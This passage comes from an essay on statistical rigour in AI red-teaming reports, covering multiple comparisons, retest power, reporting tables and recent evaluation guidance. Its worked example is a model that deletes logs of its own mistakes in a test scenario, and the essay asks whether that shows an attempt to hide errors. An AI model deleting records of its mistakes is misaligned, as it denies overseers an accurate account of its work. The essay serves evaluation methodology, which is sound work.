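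Suppose the other models again average about 20%, and any two models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. A gap of about 3.5 percentage points would then be statistically significant. If the model's true rate is 26%, the estimate in the last row of the earlier table, the retest has about an 86% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rate is 23%, the chance is only about 41%. A non-significant result would therefore be fairly good evidence against a gap of six points but not against one of three.

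This retest takes 3,600 transcripts, or 30% of the original search. The other models provide a new expected rate, so the retest doesn't rely on the 20% figure, which came from only five prompts. If the red team wants to follow up ten cells this way, it should divide the threshold by ten and write more prompts for each cell.

### The claim that survives

The claim that this model can delete logs of its own mistakes in this scenario is an existence claim, so it needs no discount at any step.

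Someone still has to read the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories of refusal with 99.0% accuracy. At that accuracy, the red team's judge would mislabel about 120 of the 12,000 transcripts. That averages a quarter of an error per cell, so scattered mistakes couldn't explain nine cases. But the judge might consistently misread something this model does, such as moving old logs to another folder, and reading the nine transcripts would reveal that. Dubois and colleagues also recommend sampling transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, to find cases it missed.

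The remaining claim, that the model can delete logs, is less impressive than the one the red team wanted to make. At the average rate, the model would delete logs in about 80 of its 1,000 transcripts, so the team could have shown this without the striking cell. The claim would be news if the developer had promised that the model never deletes logs. The nine transcripts alone also can't show that the model was trying to hide its mistakes, since it may delete old files whatever they contain. To test whether it was, the red team could run the same scenario with logs that record no mistakes.

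### What to report

Each step depends on information that readers can't recover from the headline figure of 9 in 25. The table lists what the red team should publish.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| What was searched | 12 models in 40 scenarios, 12,000 transcripts, three behaviours graded by one judge |
| Family of comparisons | 1,440 combinations of model, scenario and behaviour |
| Reference class | The other 11 models in the same scenario (20%), with the overall rate (8%) for comparison |
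| Dependence | Five prompts with five samples each, a correlation of 0.3, an effective number of about 11 |
| Local p-value | 0.16 |
| Global p-value | 0.88 for the 12 models in this scenario, close to 1 for the whole family |
| Retest | 300 new prompts for all 12 models, 86% power for a gap of six points, not yet run |
| Type of claim | Existence claim supported, claim of an unusually high rate not supported |

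A write-up of this result could be as short as: "The model deleted logs in 9 of 25 transcripts (36%), compared with 20% for other models in the same scenario. We picked this from 1,440 results, and the transcripts came from only five prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. We are retesting it on 300 new prompts."

The red team should also publish the counts for all 480 cells and all three behaviours, so that readers who prefer another reference class or a narrower family can do their own calculation.

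### Current practice

Few published evaluations come close to this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper could qualify with error bars alone, so fewer may have run a test, and presumably fewer still corrected for a search.

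The figure is approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out papers after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it didn't cover red-teaming specifically. Practice may have improved since, but red-teaming reports often rely on individual transcripts, so there is little reason to think they started from a higher level.

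### Official and community guidance

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include the number of test items and runs, measures of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. Under the standard, developers also state what evidence would have falsified their conclusions and whether they preregistered this, which would help readers judge the retest in the example. But none of the criteria covers how many comparisons the developer searched to find a result, and the standard applies to benchmarks, not red-teaming.

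*Best Practice* (2026) is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of test items, and record which settings they tried and discarded. It also describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on one part of the data and report results from another, which is also the approach recommended under the third view.

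It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for the final result, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of six to eight percentage points. The document notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage, which is important for evaluators with small benchmarks. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how often models misbehave, and the interpretation of results, so the log-deletion example, which involves all three, is outside its scope.

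NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

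Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how much results vary across runs of the same task, because an average doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time. It also recommends that they reword prompts and report how much the results change. In the example, reporting both would have shown that the 25 transcripts came from five prompts and whether one or two of those prompts produced most of the cases.

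The guide by Dubois and colleagues fits the example most closely because it is about finding patterns in transcripts. It recommends comparing every pattern with a suitable baseline, which amounts to choosing a reference class, reporting statistics for the whole set of transcripts, and using individual examples "only for communication, not conclusions". The restriction on examples is right for claims about how often a behavior occurs but too strict for claims that it occurs at all. The guide's list of good research practices doesn't include stating how many patterns the researchers looked for, although a scanner makes it easy to look for dozens.

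Summerfield and colleagues make a more flexible recommendation, to publish each example with how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. For the log-deletion cell, the report would give the 9 in 25, the 20% for other models and the five prompts. A reader could then work out most of the discount, but would still need to know that the red team had 1,440 results to choose from.
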